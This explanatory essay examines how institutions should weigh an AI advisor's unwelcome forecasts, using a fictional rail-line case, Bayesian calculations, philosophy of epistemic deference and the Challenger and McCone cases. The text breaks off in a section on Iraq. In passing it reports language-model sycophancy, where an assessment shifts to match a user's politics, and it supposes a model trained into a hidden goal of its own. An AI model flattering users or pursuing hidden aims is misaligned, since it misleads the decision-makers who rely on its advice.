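# How institutions should respond when a trusted AI advisor reaches conclusions they reject

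## What does it mean to reject the conclusion of a trusted AI advisor?

An AI advisor is an AI system that an institution consults for forecasts, analyses or recommendations, while people make the decisions. The institution may be a ministry, a company board or a central bank, and the system may be a general chatbot or a statistical model trained on one type of data.

An AI advisor's answers cause difficulty when they contradict what an institution's leaders already think. The leaders adopted the system because it is often right, but they believe it is wrong this time, and they have to act before anyone can know. Rulers have always faced this problem with engineers and treasurers who brought bad news. But an institution can ask a model the same question fifty times, rewrite its instructions, or replace it with a competitor's product within the week, none of which it could easily do with a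 chief economist.

### How governments and companies use AI advice in 2026

The UK government has a system of this kind for its largest projects. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) reported in July that its new Early Warning System uses data from departments to flag projects at risk of a "red" rating. Red is the lowest of three grades for the likelihood that a project will meet its objectives on time and within budget. *Hacking major projects*, by NISTA's lead data scientist (Grindlay, 2026), describes the system as machine learning. In March 2026, the portfolio the system draws on held 189 projects, including the high-speed railway HS2, with a combined whole-life cost of £924.2 billion. NISTA is now building the warnings into its reviews. Departments remain accountable for their projects, so the warnings are only advisory.

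CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he also promised analysts AI tools that would help draft "key judgments", the main conclusions of an assessment, but would not "do the thinking". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* says that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates decided to make the National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. The system is to analyse their decisions in real time and provide technical advice. The announcement sets out no procedure for when the cabinet disagrees with the system's advice.

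The American investment firm General Atlantic added a non-voting AI called Ada to its five-person investment committee. Ada analyses 45 years of deal data, and its verdict matches the team's 80–90% of the time, according to Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026). When they differ, someone has to decide which to follow.

Informal use is harder to see. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that the group, which campaigns on the public use of algorithms, then asked his ministry for the prompts. The ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his function as minister. If a ministry can treat a minister's chatbot use as separate from his official function, its files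 will not show whether he adopted or rejected an AI's answer.

### A fictional rail line

A fictional case makes the terms easier to fix. A transport ministry is about to build its flagship rail line. Its planners believe there is a 10% chance that the line will fail, meaning that it will not cover its costs. The ministry also consults an AI advisor with a good record on such projects, and the advisor's answer is that the line will fail. The minister announced the route two years ago and the contractors are waiting. (How far the 10% should now rise depends on how often the advisor errs, and takes a calculation of its own.)

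The ministry's advisor is *trusted* in the narrow sense that the ministry relies on it because of its record of accuracy on similar questions. Everyday usage is looser. Capgemini Research Institute, for instance, defined trust for its survey as confidence that AI can perform tasks reliably, and an executive can have that confidence without ever having compared a forecast with an outcome. Even a good record on railways is little evidence of accuracy on hospitals, and it does not show that the system is infallible or safe in every respect.

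An *unwelcome conclusion* is a finding that contradicts what the decision-makers believe or want. For example, a finding that the line won't be profitable is unwelcome to a planner who expects it to be, even if the planner has no stake in it.

"The line will not cover its costs" is a *finding*, a statement of what is or will be the case. "Cancel the line" is a *recommendation*, a statement of what to do, which depends on values as well as facts. A government that wants to connect a poor region to the capital may think the connection is worth the losses. The region's needs are not evidence against the finding, but the advisor's record on costs gives it no special authority on what the region deserves. An output such as "this line is not worth building" combines a finding with a recommendation, and the ministry has to separate them before it can know what it disagrees with.

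*Discounting* advice means moving one's own estimate towards it by less than the advisor's accuracy warrants. An *override* is a decision that goes against a finding or recommendation the institution has received. Because discounting concerns belief and an override concerns action, a ministry can do one without the other. It might dismiss the forecast but cancel the line because the budget has shrunk, or believe the forecast completely and build the line anyway.

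### Seven ways to reject advice

The ministry can ignore the forecast. Officials file it, nobody raises it at the meeting that approves the contracts, and the planning documents still show 10%. If the minister never received the forecast, then strictly speaking nobody overrode it, because nobody decided against it.

An institution can reject a conclusion by giving it too little weight. For example, planners might read a forecast, agree that it is worrying, and raise their estimate from 10% to 12% when the advisor's record warrants a much larger increase. Outsiders would find this hard to tell from open-mindedness, because they would have to work out how large the increase should have been before they could call it too small.

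Reinterpretation keeps the finding but changes what it means. The ministry decides that "fail" refers to the first ten years, or to the line without the new towns planned around it. Sometimes such a reading is correct. NISTA stresses that a red rating does not mean a project will fail, and that it often reflects scale, complexity or stage of development, so a department that treated this early warning as a prediction of failure would be misreading it. But a department whose project really is failing can give the same explanation. It helps to ask whether the ministry would have chosen its reading if the forecast had been favourable.

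Software makes it easy to ask again until the answer changes. Suppose the advisor's output varies from run to run, and one run in five favours the line. Ten runs give the ministry an 89% chance of at least one favourable report (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but it has learned nothing new about the railway. Rewording the question can change the answer faster. AlgorithmWatch had a language model draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, both of which asked what the evidence most strongly supports. One came from the office of a centre-left politician who favoured strong rules, the other from the office of a centre-right politician worried about the burden on firms. The model's assessment favoured strong regulation in the first reply and caution in the second, with "medium" confidence each time. These were small tests, and similar changes of wording often made no such difference. Still, one would expect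 this kind of reversal from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

The ministry can also consult another advisor. This is good practice if it is ready to accept the second opinion, whatever that turns out to be. But if the ministry is looking for a particular verdict, differences between models will help it find one. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested several language models, all since superseded, on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some were markedly more likely than others to recommend escalation in a crisis. An official who knew these tendencies could pick a model to get the advice they wanted.

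More drastically, the ministry can replace the model or change its instructions, data or training. Sometimes this is justified. CSIS urges security agencies to tailor models to their strategic needs, and a transport ministry should correct a model that relies on outdated construction prices. But if the ministry changes the model straight after an unwelcome forecast, and nobody tests the change against earlier lines, it removes the disagreement without settling it. Governments can also drop a supplier. Defense One reports that early in 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to phase out the tools of the AI company Anthropic, which had declined to ease restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic brought a legal challenge. The dispute was about what the government could do with the models, not about their conclusions, but a government could use the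 same power against a model whose forecasts it disliked.

The ministry can also accept the finding that the line will lose money and build it anyway, because it cares more about the region than about the loss. It then rejects a recommendation to cancel, but not the finding itself. Outsiders can check whether the ministry really accepts the finding by seeing whether it sets money aside for the losses. If it still budgets for a profit, it has ignored the finding.

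Open refusal seems to be a fairly small part of rejecting an AI's conclusion. In August and September 2025, Capgemini Research Institute asked 500 top executives how they tend to respond when AI contradicts their judgement. Only 1% follow the AI's recommendation, and 16% override it. The largest group, 39%, share their reasoning with the AI and try to reach a better decision with it. Another 27% take the matter to their team, and 17% re-run the analysis or ask for a new recommendation.

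These are executives' descriptions of their own habits, gathered by a firm that sells AI services, and they don't show who was right or how many of the team discussions ended in agreement with the AI. Capgemini counts the 17% who re-run the analysis among those "collaborating" with AI. Some surely are, but people re-run an analysis to fish for a different answer as well as to correct a bad input. The 1% looks odd beside the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), in which 64% of 2,000 chief executives said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. The two results may not conflict, because the surveys asked different people different questions, and it is easy to be comfortable with advice in general before any of it has gone against you.

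### The two errors

The ministry can reject a true conclusion and build a line that loses money for decades, or it can accept a false one and cancel a line that would have paid for itself. People who worry about stubborn ministers fear the first mistake, while those who worry about automation bias, the habit of following machine advice despite good evidence that it is wrong, fear the second.

With a fixed amount of evidence, making one error rarer tends to make the other more common. Suppose the ministry cancels any line whose probability of failure, after weighing the advisor's answer, exceeds 30%. Critics complain that it is cancelling good projects, so the ministry raises the threshold to 70%. It now builds every line between the two figures, though it cannot tell which of them are sound. If their probabilities are accurate and average 50%, the new rule lets through one bad line for every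 good one it saves.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose building a failing line wastes $4 billion, while cancelling a sound one forgoes $1 billion. If p is the probability of failure, the expected loss is 4p billion from building and (1 − p) billion from cancelling, so cancelling is better once p exceeds 20%. The ministry's original estimate of 10% justified building, but cancelling would be better if the advisor's finding more than doubled that estimate. With the two costs reversed, the threshold would be 80%. A ministry that raised its estimate from 10% to 60% because of the finding would then still have good reason to build, so it could override the advisor without discounting the finding.

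Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. For example, a new passenger count can do this if it shows which of the lines the ministry was unsure about are sound.

The ministry will also find it much easier to learn from wrongly rejecting the advice than from wrongly accepting it. If it builds the line against the advice, its accounts will eventually show whether the advisor was right, and a failure will end up in audit reports and newspapers. If it cancels the line, nobody will find out whether it would have paid for itself. Because wrongly accepted advice mostly goes unnoticed, an institution that learns only from its visible failures will defer to its advisor more and more, whether or not the advisor deserves it.

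## When is it reasonable to disbelieve an advisor you trust?

How much the ministry should defer to its advisor depends on how likely the advisor is to be wrong, and a forecast the ministry finds implausible is some evidence about that. You would believe a friend with good eyesight who reported a heron in the garden, but if the same friend reported a penguin, you would doubt the report and begin to wonder about their eyesight. Probability theory determines how much you should revise your beliefs about the penguin and the friend's eyesight.

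### How one report changes two beliefs

The planners put the chance that the line will fail at 10%. The ministry is 80% confident that the advisor is reliable, meaning that the advisor flags 90% of the lines that fail and clears 90% of those that succeed. The ministry assigns the other 20% to the possibility that the advisor is no better than a coin flip on this question, perhaps because its past successes were luck or because this line is unlike the earlier ones. The advisor now reports that the line will fail.

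Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. You multiply the hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of seeing the evidence. For example, among 1,000 hypothetical ministries in this position, 100 have a line that will fail and 900 have a sound one. In each group, four out of five advisors are reliable.

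| | Reliable advisor | Advisor no better than a coin | All reports of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line will fail | 80 cases × 0.9 = 72 reports | 20 cases × 0.5 = 10 reports | 82 |
| Line is sound | 720 cases × 0.1 = 72 reports | 180 cases × 0.5 = 90 reports | 162 |
| Both | 144 | 100 | 244 |

So 244 of the 1,000 ministries receive a report of failure. The line will fail in 82 of those cases (about 34%), and the advisor is reliable in 144 of them (about 59%). A single report has more than tripled the probability of failure and cut the ministry's confidence in the advisor from 80% to 59%.

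The other 756 ministries receive a report of success. Their advisor is reliable in 656 of these cases (8 where the line fails anyway and 648 where it is sound), so their confidence in the advisor rises to about 87%. Their estimate of the chance of failure drops to 18/756, or about 2%.

It is therefore correct for the ministry to trust the advisor less when it disagrees with them, even if this looks like vanity, provided the 10% was a good estimate. With a 10% failure rate, a reliable advisor would predict failure only 18% of the time, whereas a coin flip would predict it 50% of the time, so a prediction of failure is some evidence that the advisor is no better than a coin flip. By the same reasoning, agreement is some evidence that the advisor is reliable.

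This result depends on the 10% estimate, though. Suppose the ministry has three unrelated lines, each with an estimated 10% risk, and the advisor predicts that all three will fail. The ministry's confidence in the advisor falls to 59%, then 34%, then 16%, before anyone knows any of the outcomes. If the planners are habitually too optimistic, their estimates have led the ministry to distrust the one source that could have corrected them. A more careful ministry would allow that its planners might misjudge railways in general. It would then respond to the second and third reports by raising its estimate of the risk as well as lowering its trust in the advisor.

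"Right 90% of the time" can mean different things. Here it means that the advisor catches 90% of failing lines and clears 90% of sound ones. It could instead mean that 90% of the lines the advisor expected to fail did fail. In that case, if this line resembles those and the advisor had read the planners' files, the ministry should move to 90%. The forecast would already reflect the planners' reasons for optimism, and factoring in their 10% again would count those reasons twice. The lower figure of 34% is correct only when the planners' estimate and the report are separate pieces of evidence. Before discounting a forecast, the ministry has to find out what the 90% measures and what the advisor had read.

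### Acting on a report that is probably false

At 34%, the ministry thinks the report is about twice as likely to be false as true, but pausing construction may still be the better choice. Suppose a review during the pause would catch a failing line. The pause costs $1 billion whatever the review finds, and a failed line costs $5 billion. If p is the probability of failure, carrying on has an expected cost of $5p billion, so pausing is cheaper once p exceeds 20%.

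Before the report, continuing the work had an expected cost of $0.5 billion and was the better choice. The expected cost is now about $1.7 billion, so the ministry should pause. A minister could announce, without contradiction, that the advisor is probably mistaken and that work will stop for the review. People check smoke alarms for the same reason, even though most are set off by cooking.

The margin is fairly thin. If the ministry had started from 5% instead of 10%, the same report would have raised its estimate of the risk only to 19%, and it could reasonably have gone on building. Planners who want the line can easily convince themselves that they always thought the risk was 5%, so the starting estimate is much more credible if somebody wrote it down before the report arrived.

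### Replacing your own judgement or weighing it

All of this assumes that the ministry should weigh the report against its own view, which some philosophers dispute. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that a legitimate authority's directive *pre-empts* the recipient's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from law to belief. On her account, you still have your own reasons after hearing from an authority, but you no longer use them to settle the question. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such an authority can be a person, an object or even a strategy, which would leave room for a machine.

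The main case for pre-emption is Raz's track-record argument, which Lackey (2018) describes and attacks in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, and you form your own opinion first, then give the authority's verdict some extra weight. Your error rate falls to match the authority's in cases where this leads you to agree with it, but stays as high as before where you still disagree. So you can do as well as the authority only if you defer to it every time.

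In an invented example, the advisor is right on 90 of 100 lines and the planners on 70, with unrelated errors. They disagree on 34 lines, and the advisor is right on 27 of those. A ministry that always follows the advisor gets 90 lines right, while one that sides with its planners in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest. People tend to predict green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

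Lackey defends the rival *total evidence view*, on which an expert's word is one more piece of evidence to weigh with everything else you have. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial, whose testimony the jury has to assess along with the rest of the case. She answers the track-record argument by pointing out that you could follow an authority every time without setting your own reasons aside, because its word might always outweigh them. She also argues that some policies would work better than always obeying, such as following the authority except when you know it is wrong.

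That is true, but it helps only people who can spot the authority's mistakes. If the ministry overrode its advisor on five of the 34 disputed lines and was right about four of them, it would get 93 right and beat the advisor. But its planners are right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, or about 21%. To gain anything, the ministry must be able to choose overrides that are right more than half the time. Whether it can do this looks like the central question, and it is more an empirical question about the ministry than a philosophical one about reasons.

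Pre-emption is harder to defend when an authority's instruction is outrageous. In Zagzebski's example, your physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, to be taken until you die. Zagzebski answers that you trust your belief that this is a bad idea more than your belief that the physician is a good guide to your health, so the physician stops being an authority for you. Lackey replies that you can recognize the instruction as outrageous only by weighing it against what you knew about pills, which you can't do if the physician's word has displaced that knowledge.

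Lackey seems right, and the calculation above shows how the weighing works. If the ministry had given a claim only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, the same advisor's report would leave that chance below 0.5% and lower the ministry's confidence in the advisor from 80% to 45%. Zagzebski's physician loses authority in much the same way, so Zagzebski's reply brings back the comparison that pre-emption was meant to rule out.

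Lackey also worries about people who have chosen the wrong authority. Someone who grew up in an insular group of white supremacists may sincerely judge its leaders to be the best guides to the truth, and pre-emption would then make it rational to believe them. People who stop collecting evidence because they have an authority are also poorly prepared to judge for themselves if they lose faith in it. This gives a ministry a reason to keep its planners forecasting even if the advisor nearly always forecasts better.

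But there is a serious argument for pre-emption when the people weighing the advice may be biased. Lackey concedes its appeal with the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is very good at it. If that person weighs the colleague's verdict against their own impressions, the prejudice that distorted those impressions may also distort the weighing. In the ministry, the people who would weigh the forecast also announced the route. Even if the total evidence view is correct about what an unbiased reasoner should do, an institution with a stake in the answer might get closer to the truth by accepting the advisor's conclusion without weighing it against its own judgment.

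### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems that do better than human experts in some domain. One might expect pre-emption to suit them particularly well, since the best narrow systems are very accurate and never get tired. Lange argues that the usual objections also become more serious. People who see a system succeed again and again may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It is also hard to tell when it is out of its depth, because it does not hesitate as a person would. (This applies less to recent language models, which can state their confidence and print pages of reasoning, though neither is a guarantee of how they reached the answer.)

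Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, who both hold versions of the total evidence view, object that pre-emption makes people stop basing their beliefs on reasons that supported them. Lange thinks the problem is worse when the advisor is an opaque machine. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of the machine's unexplained diagnosis may be left with no medical reasons for believing it.

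Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Surprise is not one of the four conditions, so if none of them holds, the ministry is supposed to defer, however unlikely it thought failure was beforehand. Lange describes the AI's output as a reason to combine with one's own, but the rule only lets the ministry defer or not defer. That does little harm when the user had no real opinion to begin with, or when the system has already taken the user's evidence into account. It does more harm when the ministry has good separate evidence, because the rule can't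 produce an answer like 34%.

The condition about conflicting authorities is also very easy to meet, because so many models are for sale that a ministry can nearly always find one that disagrees. "Comparably reliable" should therefore mean having a comparable record on the same kind of question. A famous name or a high score on general benchmarks is not enough.

Lange concludes that few current systems meet the standard for deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain and continuing checks on its reliability, and its users would need a way to notice when one of the four conditions applied. Medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest. A ministry that has bought a general chatbot and never scored its forecasts has much less reason to defer to it than the ministry in the example has to defer to its advisor.

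### May the disputed conclusion count against the advisor?

In the calculation, the ministry lowered its confidence in the advisor because the advisor contradicted its planners. One could object that this is circular, because the ministry is using its belief that the line will succeed to discredit the only source that disagrees.

Philosophers who study *peer disagreement* debate what you should do when someone as well informed and competent as you reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle called Independence. Under this principle, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own view when you judge how seriously to take someone's disagreement with it. Without a rule like this, a layman could dismiss a whole profession by arguing that P is true, so all the experts who deny it must be wrong.

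Elga (2007) argues for a closely related view in *Reflection and Disagreement*. In his example, you and a friend you consider an equally good judge watch many horse races and often disagree about which horse won, but you never learn the results. If it were reasonable to be 70% confident that you were right in each disagreement, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge from the disagreements alone. Elga thinks this is absurd. The case of the ministry whose trust in its advisor fell to 16% after three unwelcome forecasts looks uncomfortably similar.

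Elga's remedy is to ask what chance you would have given yourself, before considering the question, of being right in a disagreement of this kind. For the ministry, this means setting aside the traffic model and the business case and checking the planners' track record. If 10% of the lines they approved as confidently as this one failed, their 10% estimate is justified and the Bayesian result stands, with a 34% chance of failure and 59% confidence in the advisor. If 20% of those lines failed, the ministry should start from 20% instead of the planners' 10%, and the same report then leads to a 53% chance of failure and 68% confidence in the advisor.

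So Independence and Bayes' rule need not conflict. The ministry may count the disagreement against its advisor as much as its planners' track record justifies, but their confidence about this line gives it no further reason to do so. The two approaches give different answers when the planners are more confident than their record warrants, which is also when the ministry most needs the advisor.

It can be reasonable to disbelieve a trusted advisor whose answer seems ridiculous. Elga discusses a case of Christensen's in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates the share as $28 while the other gets $280. Elga allows the first to stay confident, because finding an answer insane is itself a fact about the disagreement, and you can ask how often you have been right when you felt that way. A ministry can likewise check how often forecasts that its officials once laughed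 at came true. If half of them did, the fact that officials find a forecast ridiculous is no evidence against it.

Christensen treats a more careful calculation similarly. Suppose you work out your share of a bill as $43 on paper and again with a calculator, and check it several times, but your equally careful friend gets $45. Two people this careful almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. You know that you aren't joking or drunk, but you can't be as sure about your friend, so you may reasonably stick to $43. A ministry seldom has this advantage over its advisor, because its own most likely error is wishful thinking, which it can't rule out by introspection.

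In the best-known reply, *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Thomas Kelly (2010) objects to the view that equally good judges should always split the difference, because that view ignores what the original evidence supports. In one of his cases, which Christensen retells, two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One correctly arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If both move to 50%, the one who reasoned well has given up as much as the one who reasoned badly. Under the same rule, two people who are both badly wrong, at 70% and 90%, could meet at 80% and count as reasonable. Kelly holds that the rational response depends on all the evidence, including the evidence the two people started with.

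Christensen accepts that the person who misread the evidence is still irrational after compromising. He replies that Independence is about how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't repair every mistake people had already made. His reply seems fair. Kelly may well be right about what an ideal judge would believe, but his advice is hard for a ministry to use, because officials who have misread the traffic data are as sure that it supports them as officials who have read it correctly.

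Another objection is stronger against Independence as a general rule. In *From Independence to Conciliationism*, Lord (2013) imagines that you have just moved into a flat where letters for a former tenant, Adams, keep arriving. A sorter at the post office believes Adams still lives there, but you know that only you and your roommate do. You should obviously dismiss the sorter's opinion, and you should be able to do so by citing the facts that convinced you. Independence would forbid you from using those facts. Lord finds a version of Independence limited to equals with the same evidence harder to refute, but doubts that one too.

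The debate is still open. Christensen (2018) acknowledges apparent counterexamples to Independence, and Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports that the wider view that disagreement should make us much less confident has been received largely negatively. The ministry needs only a modest version of Independence. If its officials know something that the advisor did not, they may say so and rely on it. If both worked from the same files, the officials should use their own track record to judge how far to trust their view.

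### Good reasons and convenient ones

Philosophers call a consideration that weakens the support for a belief a *defeater*. Lange distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence for the opposite conclusion, from undercutting ones, which cast doubt on the source. A new passenger count showing strong demand would rebut the forecast of failure. Discovering that the advisor had used the wrong map would undercut it. People often confuse the two. If the ministry finds that the forecast was worthless, it should go back to its original 10% rather than treat the finding as evidence of success.

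Officials have good reason to doubt the advisor when a question falls outside the domain where it was tested. Perhaps it earned its record on suburban lines and this one crosses a mountain range. If the ministry is only 20% confident that the advisor is reliable on such lines, a report of failure raises its estimate of the risk from 10% to 13%, which is below the threshold for pausing. But officials have to name the difference and explain why it matters, because every railway differs from the others in some way.

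The advisor may also have lacked information. Elga's example is a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. Working that out can take guesswork with a human expert, but the ministry can often give an AI advisor the missing document and ask again. This differs from asking until the answer changes, provided that officials also add any missing documents that count against the line and accept the new answer.

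A known bias can also justify disbelief, depending on its direction. Suppose the advisor is a pessimist that flags 90% of failing lines but also half of the sound ones. Its report of failure then raises the risk only from 10% to 17%. Now suppose instead that it tends to tell ministries what they hope to hear. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) mentions this tendency, sycophancy, among the features of language models that affect whether we are justified in relying on them. If such an advisor flags only half of the failing lines and just 2% of the sound ones, its report of failure raises the risk from 10% to 74%. Officials who dismiss an unwelcome forecast because "these models just flatter people" are therefore mistaken, since a tendency to flatter makes such a forecast stronger evidence.

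Finally, the ministry may find signs of tampering or of the model having its own aims. A rival contractor might have altered the cost data, or training might have given the model a goal that cancelling the line would serve. If the advisor would have predicted failure whether or not the line was sound, its prediction carries no information and the ministry stays at 10%. But the ministry needs actual signs, because its initial 20% doubt already included the possibility that something was wrong with the advisor. Lowering its trust again because the answer was unpleasant would count that possibility twice.

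An institution can also use any of these reasons as an excuse. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, discusses her critics' example of a father who refuses to accept strong evidence that his son has died in a war. He could make his beliefs consistent again by giving up any that conflict with his hope that his son is alive. A ministry can do the same by finding fault with the model, then the data, then the consultant who checked them, until nothing it still accepts contradicts the plan.

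A useful test is whether ministry officials would have accepted the same method if they had liked the result. If they reject the forecast because it relies on construction prices from three years ago, but last spring they accepted a favourable forecast for another line that used the same prices, then the prices are not their real reason. The ministry's files are better evidence than officials' sincere assurances, since almost anyone can believe they would have been just as strict with good news.

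The test allows the ministry to react differently to the two answers. A surprising forecast should lower its confidence in the advisor somewhat, as the fall to 59% showed, and it is sensible to check an unexpected result more carefully. But if the ministry checks only the forecasts it dislikes, it will correct false alarms and miss false reassurances. Its forecasts will then be too optimistic overall, even if every error it finds is genuine.

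## What has happened when institutions rejected their human experts?

Institutions have been overruling AI advisors for only a few years and have published little about how they did it. Governments have overruled engineers, analysts and statisticians for much longer. After the worst outcomes, inquiries took testimony and archives eventually opened, so we can see who disbelieved whom and why.

### The night before the Challenger launch

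On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) before the next morning's launch. They were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas from leaking through the joints of each booster, because rubber stiffens in the cold. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold O-rings to sealing a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

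That evening they put their case to NASA by telephone. Soot had leaked past a seal on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, so Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the NASA managers doubted the link with cold because soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. They also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. One senior NASA engineer said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked.

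Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went on arguing, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, the most senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. The next morning, the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

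The NASA managers' objections had some basis, because the evidence about temperature was thin. Their mistake was to require near certainty of danger before stopping the launch, even though stopping wrongly would only have delayed it and launching wrongly could kill the crew. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that they weren't. Almost any warning fails that test, because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

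Managers overrode the engineers' objection, and the officials with final authority never heard about it. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project office at NASA's Marshall center, testified that he decided not to report it to his superiors. Late that night his subordinate Lawrence Mulloy spoke to the program manager about rough seas that might delay the recovery of the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings because he thought his own level had already resolved the matter. The commission considered it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

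### A CIA director who was right about Cuba and wrong about Vietnam

John McCone, who became CIA director in late 1961, rejected the work of the same analysts twice in about five months. These analysts, the Board of National Estimates and its staff, drafted the joint assessments of all the US intelligence agencies.

In August 1962, as the Soviet Union shipped large amounts of military equipment to Cuba, an American U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites there. Most officials saw them as ordinary defences, since Moscow had given the same missiles to other allies. John McCone, the CIA director, thought such expensive defences made sense only if they were meant to stop American planes from photographing something worse, probably ballistic missiles that could reach the United States. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises the cables he sent from his honeymoon in France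 to argue this. The CIA's Board of National Estimates replied that other explanations were more reasonable. In an estimate issued on 19 September, it judged that placing such ballistic missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice.

Kent (1964), the board's chairman, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. The analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they relied on how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and assumed that Moscow knew how angrily Americans would react. Observers in Cuba had sent more than a thousand reports over six months, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have described the missiles. Kent thought that two or three at most should have made the analysts stop and think, and none of those had arrived in time. Smith (2007) answers in *The Perils of Analysis* that the analysts had never tested their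 assumption about what Moscow understood.

McCone had no photographs of missiles either, but he pushed for the flights that could get them. On 10 September, White House and State Department officials had restricted U-2 flights to the coast and small parts of the interior because they feared losing a plane. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes how McCone fought this restriction after his return. On 4 October he told a White House committee that nobody had photographed the western end of the island for over a month. His own account, *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, describes "some heat" in the discussion. On 9 October the committee agreed to a flight over western Cuba, and on 14 October the plane photographed the missile sites. Holland calculates that a U-2 could have found evidence nearly a month earlier.

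McCone's colleagues had reasons to distrust him. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and in August he had suggested faking an attack on the US base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. Someone who always suspects the worst of Moscow will sometimes be right. But his colleagues didn't have to trust his judgement to act on his argument, because they could check it with photographs.

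In February 1963 the board sent forward a draft estimate that said the struggle in South Vietnam would be long and costly at best. It listed weak leadership, poor morale, bad intelligence and Communist infiltration of the South Vietnamese army. Ford recounts in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that McCone rebuked the analysts in front of a packed room for disagreeing with "the people who know Vietnam best", and told them to get those people's views.

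Nearly all the people he named were senior officials responsible for the policy, including the general who commanded the American advisers in Saigon. They all found the draft too gloomy. The commander wanted it to acknowledge "steady and notable progress". The army's chief of staff said the passage on poor South Vietnamese leadership needed heavy qualification and the American advisory team was very sensitive about the subject. The analysts who had written the draft stood by it. One of them reported that almost every mid-ranking officer back from Vietnam told military intelligence the same thing in private, though such views seldom appeared in official correspondence. The board gave in anyway. The final version, dated 17 April, began with the statement that Communist progress "has been blunted and that the situation is improving".

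Riots against the South Vietnamese government broke out three weeks later, and in November its president was overthrown and killed. McCone admitted he had been wrong, apologised to Kent and promised not to do it again. Michael Forrestal, a White House aide who had criticised the draft as too pessimistic, later complained about the old problem of letting people who run operations evaluate the results.

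Ford says himself that he is not a neutral witness, because he helped to write the draft. When another CIA author speculated that the original version could have given policymakers serious second thoughts, Ford called this a nice tribute, "if overstated". Policymakers' response to later estimates supports his caution. In *The US Decision to Go Big* he describes how they ignored judgements and war games that cast doubt on the bombing of North Vietnam.

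McCone had just been right about Cuba when he made this mistake, and Ford thinks the Cuba episode was almost certainly part of the reason. The board had embarrassed McCone with a badly wrong estimate, the White House was blaming him for it, and now the same analysts wanted him to contradict most of the president's advisers. He had some reason to trust them less, but their error on Cuba was weak evidence about their accuracy on Vietnam. On Cuba they had been guessing at the intentions of a secretive foreign leader, while on Vietnam they were describing an army that American officers watched every day.

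McCone also handled his doubts differently in the two cases. Over Cuba he asked for photographs that could have proved him wrong, but over Vietnam he consulted the people whose work the analysts were judging, so their agreement with one another was weak evidence. The transport ministry would be doing the same as McCone did over Vietnam if it sent its advisor's forecast to the rail line's planners and counted their objections as independent opinions.

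### The dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies said in a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

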